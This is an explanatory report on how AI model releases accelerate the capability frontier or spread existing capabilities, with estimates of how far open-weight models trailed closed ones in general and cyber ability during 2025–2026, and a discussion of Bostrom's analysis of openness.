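# Advancing the AI frontier versus spreading existing capabilities: the two effects of a model release

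## What is the difference between advancing the frontier and spreading a capability?

A model release is when an AI developer lets people outside its own organisation use or copy a model. A release can have two different effects, acceleration and diffusion. Acceleration is how much sooner a capability first exists anywhere because of the release. For example, the first system able to break into a well-defended computer network might arrive in March instead of June. Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to people and organisations who did not have it. In debates over model releases, the word concerns who can obtain the capability, whether or not they use it, though economists also use it for the adoption of a technology across firms and households.

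The frontier is the highest level of a capability that any AI system has reached at a given date. Acceleration makes the frontier advance sooner, while diffusion brings a level of capability the frontier has already passed to more people. Each effect is the difference between what happens with the release and what would have happened without it, so launch dates alone cannot establish either.

Nuclear policy has an older pair of terms for a similar distinction. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Nuclear Nonproliferation* defines horizontal proliferation as the spread of nuclear weapons to countries without them, and vertical proliferation as the qualitative improvement of existing stockpiles. Richard Haass, in Project Syndicate's *The Other Proliferation* (2024), also counts growth in the number of weapons as vertical. He points out that vertical proliferation can set off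 horizontal proliferation. For example, North Korea's arsenal feeds public pressure in South Korea for a bomb of its own. The parallel with AI is loose. A country that wants its first bomb needs fissile material and years of work, while a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. A state can also enlarge its stockpile without making any weapon better than the best that already exists, which would not count as acceleration.

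### Weights and the three frontiers

That file consists of the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, describes them as determining how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, pass it on, or fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes.

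An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and pipeline. A closed model is one that outsiders can use, if at all, only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat website or an application programming interface (API). An API lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers.

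The developer of a closed model can charge for use, watch for abuse and cut off customers, but it loses most of these abilities once it publishes the weights. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that monitoring, user bans and classifiers (programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model) all depend on control over access, so no developer can apply them to every copy of a public model. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.

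There are three frontiers. The private frontier is the best level reached by any model a developer holds, released or not. The public frontier is the best level among models the public can use, and the open-weight frontier is the best among models whose weights people can download. The private frontier is always at least as high as the public one, which is always at least as high as the open-weight one. A release can move one without moving the others. For example, a company raises only the open-weight frontier if it publishes weights that are slightly better than any published before but worse than the best commercial service. Only the private frontier rises when a company trains a record-breaking model and keeps it secret.

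The private frontier is ahead of the public one. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an internal "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, data generation and long multi-step tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it and described training such exploratory versions as a standard part of its research. By November the gap seems to have grown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than anything they had released. The sources did not measure the gap, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives some idea of its size. An Anthropic mathematician produced the proof using a research version of Claude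 that nobody outside the company could use.

### Two dates and an invented timeline

A little notation keeps the effects apart. Let F be the date on which a particular capability first exists anywhere, and let A(g) be the date on which a group g can first use it. A group might be one company's paying customers, or a country's hospitals, or criminals with little technical skill. The staff of the developer are a group too, so F is simply the earliest of all the access dates. For any release:

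Acceleration = F without the release − F with the release

Diffusion to g = A(g) without the release − A(g) with the release

A positive number means the release brought the date forward. Acceleration can in principle be negative, if a release holds the leaders back.

In an invented example, a laboratory trains a model with a new capability in month 0 and sells access to it from month 3. In month 9, another developer publishes the weights of a model that matches it. If that developer had not published, a third would have released equally good weights in month 11. The capability exists from month 0 with or without the month-9 release, so F does not change and acceleration is zero. For people who could not buy from the laboratory, or who needed their own copy, A(g) is month 9 instead of month 11, so diffusion is two months. For customers satisfied with the laboratory's service, diffusion is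 zero, because they would have had the capability from month 3 either way.

Those two months are much shorter than the lag, which is the time between the first closed model to reach a given level and the first open-weight model to match it. In the example, the lag is nine months counted from when the laboratory's model first exists, or six counted from its public launch. Both figures measure the time between events that actually happened, so neither measures what the month-9 release changed. That depends on when other weights would have come without it, which in the example is month 11.

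Outsiders often cannot tell when month 0 was. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, dates the first internal use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to 24 February of that year, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. Anyone who dated the model's abilities from the announcement would put F at least six weeks too late.

The month-9 release also affects preparation time, the period between when a capability first exists and when it becomes widely available without safeguards. Software vendors and governments can use this time to build defences. If users can remove any safeguards that came with the weights, the release shortens preparation time from eleven months to nine.

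Suppose the month-9 developer publishes its weights along with a training method that the leading laboratory had not found. The laboratory adopts the method and reaches the next capability in month 19 instead of month 20. F for the original capability is still month 0, but F for the next one is a month earlier. The release therefore causes two months of diffusion and one month of acceleration.

The example also shows that a release can only accelerate capabilities the released model doesn't already have, because those it has existed once it was trained, before anyone outside had access. The exception is a frontier model that its developer would never have built except to publish it. The fair comparison is then with a world without that model, so the model's own capabilities can also count towards acceleration. This exception makes no difference in the invented timeline, since the published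 weights only matched what the laboratory had.

### Access dates differ from group to group

A group may not be able to use a model on the day it is published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the availability of a model from access to it, which also takes hardware, money and skill. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost $200,000 or more, not counting servers. The figure for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, was about $256,000. DeepSeek also made smaller, weaker versions of its reasoning model that could run on a personal computer. It did this through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. For a university department without the machines to run the full model, A(g) is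 the day when it can rent the hardware or pay a hosting company to run the weights, which may be some time after publication.

The other half of the calculation is when the group would have got the capability anyway. Even if the developer restricts access, the group may get a substitute, meaning a comparable capability, through a rival's model, theft or independent development. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this date mathematically. Each route has a constant chance per year of delivering a substitute to a given group, and the date is set by the first route to succeed. If the routes' rates add up to λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. In the paper's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. An immediate release that both groups could use straight away would therefore bring the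 defenders' date forward by more than the adversaries'.

Those rates are illustrative, and different rates can reverse the order. Real cases still require estimating A(g) separately for each group, and for a capability specified closely enough to tell whether a substitute is adequate. Commey notes that a model may be able to replace another for finding software vulnerabilities but be unable to carry out an intrusion on its own. The same comparison with substitutes underlies marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

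Developers sometimes estimate when substitutes will arrive. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and expected rivals to release similarly powerful models in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If that forecast was right, a general release in April would have given the public this level of capability 6 to 18 months sooner than no release. The forecast came from an interested party, and its range is wide.

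### What each kind of release can do

Closed releases spread capabilities too. In the invented timeline, the laboratory's commercial launch gave its customers the capability six months before any weights were published, which changed much more for them than the month-9 release did for anyone. In a closed release, the developer decides which groups get access first and can change that order later, so one model can have many access dates. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations while everyone else waited. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records several releases to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026.

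Closed releases can also accelerate AI development. *Beware delaying public deployment* explains that once a model is on sale, other developers can distil it or use it to automate part of their own AI research. The essay treats this as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but one that the benefits outweigh. Keeping a model internal can still accelerate development, because the developer's own staff can use it to help build the next model.

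| What the developer does | F for later capabilities | A(g) for the model's own capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to a closed model at the frontier | Can move earlier, if outsiders use the model for AI research or distil it | Earlier for customers the developer accepts; the developer can withdraw access |
| Publishes weights behind the frontier | Stays put unless the release helps the leaders indirectly, for instance through a new method | Earlier for anyone able to run the weights who had no substitute; irreversible |
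| Publishes weights at the frontier | Can move earlier, since every rival can study and build on the best model | Earlier for the same broad group, and probably by longer, since few substitutes exist; irreversible |
| Keeps a frontier model internal | Can move earlier, if staff use the model for AI research | No change outside the developer, barring theft or a leak |

Publication behind the frontier is the most common case for open weights, and its direct effect is entirely on A(g). Acceleration is hardest to judge in this case because it can come only through indirect routes of the kind the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed in 2017.

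### Why spread and a lasting lead can coexist

Capabilities spread even when nobody releases anything, because training gets cheaper. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a simple model of how such falls in cost affect leaders and followers. An investment of i dollars buys computation b = f_h(i), where f_h is the price performance of hardware. That computation yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is the efficiency of the training algorithms. Combining the two gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), which they shorten to p = f_c(i), where f_c is compute efficiency. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so f_c(i) rises over time for every i.

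They derive two effects from this. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance requires less and less investment, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed investment buys more and more performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels no one has reached before. Both effects come from the same improvement. Pilz and colleagues illustrate them with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, all waiting for a "Capability X". The large investor gets it first, the company after another round of efficiency gains, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor and the company have both moved well beyond it.

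Suppose the cost of reaching any given level of capability halves every year and the leader spends ten times as much as a follower. The follower reaches each level once its cost has fallen tenfold, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 years. Everything the leader can do today spreads to the follower within that time, but the follower stays 3.3 years behind. Pilz and colleagues cite a figure that the largest investors have doubled their spending on training computation every two years. If the leader's budget grew at that rate and the follower's stayed flat, the gap would grow by half a year every year.

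Leads can also shrink. If performance hits a ceiling, or further gains stop being useful, cheaper training helps the leaders little while others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a big budget has given hardly any advantage at this task since. The model is conceptual and includes no estimate of how steep the curves are for any real system. Its basic form also assumes equal access to efficiency gains, which is less and less true. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

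For model releases, the most important assumption in the basic version is that each actor has only the models it can afford to train. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect a short "critical period" between a leader's discovery of a capability and its reproduction by many groups with fewer resources, even if leaders share nothing. Publishing weights shortens that period, because one developer pays for the training and others don't have to train the model themselves. How long an individual or a small firm waits then depends much less on its own budget than on how far the best-funded developer willing to publish trails the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that this lag averaged four months in the first months of 2026.

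## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models when they are released?

Nearly every open-weight language model has reproduced abilities that some closed model had first. Most measurements from 2026 put the delay at two to seven months, and Epoch AI's average is four months. The delay looks longer on tests with secret questions, at around eight to ten months.

### Turning scores into dates

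Researchers calculate the lag using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that gives every model a comparable score. They take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days major open-weight releases since May 2024 were behind the frontier, using a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, exactly 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. In 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

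These lags are measured on the day of release, and the gap grows afterwards. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the open-weight frontier was 93 days behind. The average lag over every day of the year will therefore be higher than the average over release days, even if both cover the same models.

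Another way to measure the gap is to compare scores on a single day. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Pro was then about six points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to nearly eight points, although Kimi K2.6 still matched the same older models.

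Score gaps don't convert directly into months either. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, yet the average lag over the same period was four months. Part of the difference between eight months and four comes from how Epoch's researchers treated near-ties.

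### General ability

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the analysis took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, the analysis resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

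That is a lenient rule. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher would have raised the average lag from four months to six. The choice of rule matters a lot for Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Kimi's uncertainty interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which included the scores of both models and several newer ones.

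An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, from October 2025, found an average lag of about three months since January 2023 (3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). Epoch AI averaged over score levels instead of days, measuring how long open-weight models took to reach each level after closed ones did. The newer four-month figure comes from a different calculation and falls inside the older interval, so the difference is only weak evidence that the lag has grown.

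Individual cases varied far more than the averages. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model of mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka, using a different index, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most, since Opus 4.7 came out in mid-April. But on CAISI's own software test, which Z.ai could not have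 trained on, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below even Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

The gap is similar for visual and spatial reasoning. In a September 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

### Hacking ability

Governments have paid most attention to the lag in cyber capabilities, because it limits how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those requiring an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every difficulty level as the best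 closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

For the second, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

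Together, the tests gave a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI cautions that the shorter lag does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Early evidence on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared it with closed models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

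The six to seven months are counted to October, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public since 28 August, only about four to five months after the first closed models to pass 160. On this evidence, an open-weight model came close to the April jump sooner than AISI's older figures suggested. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar view in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview five months before it, could build complete working attacks on software without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its findings are consistent with Epoch's scores.

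### The Kimi K3 assessment

Kimi K3 came between the two GLM models and did much worse on cyber tests than expected from its general scores. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment on 23 July.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

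The other test, "The Last Ones", was a multi-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, two of them in six or seven attempts out of ten, so Kimi K3 reproduced an existing capability, less reliably than those two.

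The assessment does not estimate the lag in months, because it compares scores at one date. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they based their overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, which is more than an ordinary customer could get from them.

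| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
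| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, as of October |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release; 93 on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag is much longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks recorded when a closed model first crossed each score threshold and when an open one followed. The lag was about 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on the private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on tasks built to resemble them, which raises scores more than ability. If developers of open-weight models do this more than closed laboratories, public benchmarks understate the lag. Epoch AI suspects that its own four-month figure is too low for the same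 reason.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows the pattern. On a public set of high-school competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's private test, in which a model must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Training on the test doesn't explain all of the variation in these gaps, because a test can hardly separate strong models when they all answer nearly every question correctly.

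The private figure may also be too high. People who run private tests often use another company's copy of the open model instead of the developer's own service, so that the questions don't leak, and faulty copies lower the score. The private benchmarks also covered somewhat different abilities from the public ones (all three of the analysis's reasoning tests were private), so secrecy may account for only part of the difference. The true general lag is probably between the two ranges.

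Open-weight models' lag on cyber tasks also differs from their general lag, but not in a consistent direction. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall. Kimi K3 was three months behind on Raschka's general index but far behind on exploit development. What a developer chooses to train for seems to matter more than any fixed disadvantage on cyber tasks.

A model's score also depends on how much work the tester puts into getting good answers from it. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai on mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models, so it thinks its results slightly understate their capabilities. Limits on computing can also distort comparisons, but they do not seem to have done so in AISI's short tasks. When AISI raised the limit twentyfold, each open-weight model still matched the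 same closed models.

All these estimates count from a closed model's public release, or at best its announcement, but the capability existed before then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public could use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

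The choice of starting date can change a lag a great deal. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model on Raschka's index in December 2026, was 175 days behind Fable 5 when its weights came out. If the ability dates from mid-February, Ergo's lag was 289 days. The longer figure matters for acceleration, and the shorter one for a group that could have used the closed service. Amazon also had Ergo before publishing it, so neither figure measures how much later Amazon reached that level internally.

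### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think open-weight developers are catching up faster. They divide language models into three eras, choose benchmarks suited to each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of the era. In the reasoning era, this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to an updated R1 in May 2025. The current era is that of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In this era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. By their measure, the time to catch up roughly halved with each era.

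Their method measures how quickly followers copy a breakthrough, and the result depends on which model is counted as the start of an era. It is less informative about the lag between breakthroughs, when closed laboratories have already moved on. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI's cyber figures fell over roughly the same period.

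In June, Dborin (2026) showed in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. On one general index from Artificial Analysis, the lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months throughout, with almost no trend. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. He used a different index from the one Dborin had extrapolated, but open-weight models had clearly not caught up. Lags of two to six months at release have been normal since 2024, and there is little evidence of a lasting change in either direction.

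### How much does distillation explain?

Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a frontier laboratory finds a new approach and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and reproduce it. Distillation shortens this process because a follower can train on the answers of the leader's model as well as guess at the leader's methods. The follower first needs access to that model, though, so distillation is better at keeping the lag short than at removing it.

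In the most prominent allegation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. The Decoder suggests this could explain the model's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but little about building attacks. A model trained on them would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did.

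The explanation is plausible, but Moonshot would have got the same scores if it had trained the model less on exploit development. The dates also limit Fable's possible contribution. Fable 5 became public on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so without earlier access Moonshot had about five weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Those answers could have improved the last stage of training, but they could hardly account for the whole model.

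GLM-5.3 further complicates the argument. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, evidently made large gains in cyber abilities, where distillation from Claude offers little help because closed models filter their answers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports figures from Z.ai that show ExploitBench scores rising from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3 within about two months. Z.ai said the cyber abilities had developed faster than it expected.

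None of this shows by how many months distillation shortens the lag. It probably helps most with abilities that closed services sell with few restrictions, such as programming. Published research and cheaper training would let followers catch up without distillation, though perhaps more slowly.

### Open-weight models that were first

Few general-purpose open-weight models have clearly led the world. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, while Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months. None of those frontier models therefore came from the Chinese companies that made most of the strongest recent open-weight releases. The American open-weight model that came closest to leading, Llama 3.1 405B, matched the top models in 2024 but did not surpass them. In October 2026 two closed American models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, shared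 the top of the index.

An open-weight model may match the frontier on a single benchmark. Z.ai reported that its own model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, less than one point above Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 was worse than both at turning flaws into working attacks.

Z.ai also said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had already found more than 10,000 in critical software. GLM-5.3 may therefore have set a record on one test without introducing a new kind of ability.

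Outside tests support a more modest view of GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. KrASIA reports that FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, ranked GLM-5.3 second to Fable 5.

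Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3, the other candidate, may score higher than Fable 5 on their composite of four benchmarks for agents. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's surrounding software was better and partly because developers can train for public benchmarks. Raschka's index put Kimi K3 95 days behind the frontier. Because Kimi K3 trails on this second composite, its possible lead on the first is weak evidence of a new capability.

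General indexes leave out specialised scientific models, so these have to be considered separately. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was the most accurate system of its kind when DeepMind published its weights in July 2021, so the open-weight frontier in that field was also the overall frontier. The capability was older than the published weights, because AlphaFold 2 had won the field's main blind competition in November 2020. The lags of language models do not show how often open-weight models lead in such fields.

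### What a positive lag proves

An open-weight model that follows a closed model of the same capability level does not directly accelerate that capability, as with the month-9 release in the invented timeline. This holds whether Amazon's Ergo was six months behind or more than nine. Unreleased closed models strengthen the conclusion because they can only move F earlier.

This conclusion applies only to the ability a test measures. A model can trail on a composite index and still lead on one of its components, or at something no benchmark covers. GLM-5.3's CyberGym score, for example, would need checking before anyone ruled out direct acceleration in cybersecurity. Even if the score were confirmed as a record, a closed laboratory might already have a better unreleased model.

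An open-weight model that trails the frontier at release may still affect later capabilities. It might pass on a new training method to other developers, or take enough of the leaders' customers to change what they build next. Comparing models' scores and release dates would not detect either effect.

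## Can an open-weight model that trails the frontier still speed it up?

An open-weight model that trails the frontier can speed it up only by changing what the leading developers know or decide to do. Its release could affect them in four ways: it may disclose a useful method, outside researchers may make discoveries with the weights, competition may change the leaders' plans, and investors may put more or less money into AI. New methods and discoveries can only help the leaders, but competition and changes in investment could either speed them up or slow them down. The net effect is probably small for most releases, but it could grow as AI models do more of the research.

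### Bostrom's argument

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as practicable speeds up AI progress. The first effect of such openness is faster use of existing techniques, or diffusion, because copying software costs almost nothing. Bostrom expected this effect to be small because so much AI research was already public. Leading developers have since become more secretive, so one disclosure may now matter more.

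The effect on the rate of progress is harder to predict. Researchers who can read each other's work duplicate less of it and don't have to negotiate over patents. But a company that cannot keep its ideas to itself earns less from them, and may then spend less on finding new ones. It can still earn something, because rivals need time to copy an idea and it can charge for support while giving away its software. Bostrom concluded that a general rule pushing all developers towards openness could speed up progress or slow it down.

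He thought a single developer's decision to publish was more likely to speed progress, because other companies could still profit from their own secrets. This conclusion applied only if the research was theoretical or about better processes, rather than a product that competed directly with commercial ones. The developer also had to be giving up money that it would otherwise have spent on something with no effect on technology.

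An open-weight model fits these conditions badly. It competes directly with paid services, and a company such as Moonshot would presumably spend much of any extra revenue on training. Bostrom also cites a 2003 growth model by Saint-Paul in which free innovation can lower the growth rate by crowding out too much commercial innovation.

Over the long term, Bostrom worried more about how close the race would be than about its speed. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. Suppose the leader needs six more months to make a finished system safe, but its lead is shorter. A less careful rival would overtake it during that work. The leader would also lose its lead if it adopted a safety measure that made its system much slower. The average open-weight lag of four months is shorter than the six months in this example, although the leaders'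 unreleased models make their real lead longer.

A race can become closer without speeding up, because followers can catch up while the leader reaches its next capability on the same date as before. The leader gets there sooner if it responds by spending more on research or skipping time-consuming safety work. Bostrom expected small increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development.

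### Methods the leaders can copy

Outsiders can learn a model's architecture (how its calculations fit together) from its weights and the code needed to run them. They can learn much less about how the developer trained it, so they depend on what the developer publishes. DeepSeek has published a lot about its methods, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) describes new components of the architecture, a new algorithm for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and ways of designing the software and hardware together.

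Other open-weight developers have copied several of these methods. Moonshot used multi-head latent attention in Kimi K2, according to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*. This method saves memory by compressing the model's record of the conversation so far. Z.ai built GLM-5 with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which skips the less relevant parts of a long text, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*.

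In the year after R1, the leading Chinese models also converged on "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network at each step. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* attributes this partly to R1's example and partly to the need to control costs, so Chinese developers might have made the same choice without R1.

All of these adopters were behind the frontier, so their borrowing shows methods spreading among followers. A method speeds up the frontier only if a leader uses it too. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model should improve performance even in training runs larger than any before. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps followers. Leaders can also copy methods easily. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that developers with a lot of computing power can learn from those with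 little, especially when the latter publish their models. Closed developers rarely disclose which borrowed methods they use, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a method that saves a tenth of the computation equals roughly five weeks of ordinary progress (3 to the power of 0.096 is about 1.11, or 1/0.9, and 0.096 years is about five weeks). The leader benefits only for as long as it would otherwise have lacked the method, so the benefit lasts two months if it would have found the method itself two months later, and there is none if it had already found it in secret.

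Leading developers probably already have many such methods. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of computing power, developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with more computation) and reasoning models. Developers with less computing power have a stronger reason to look for ways to save it, but testing whether a method works at scale also takes a lot of computing power.

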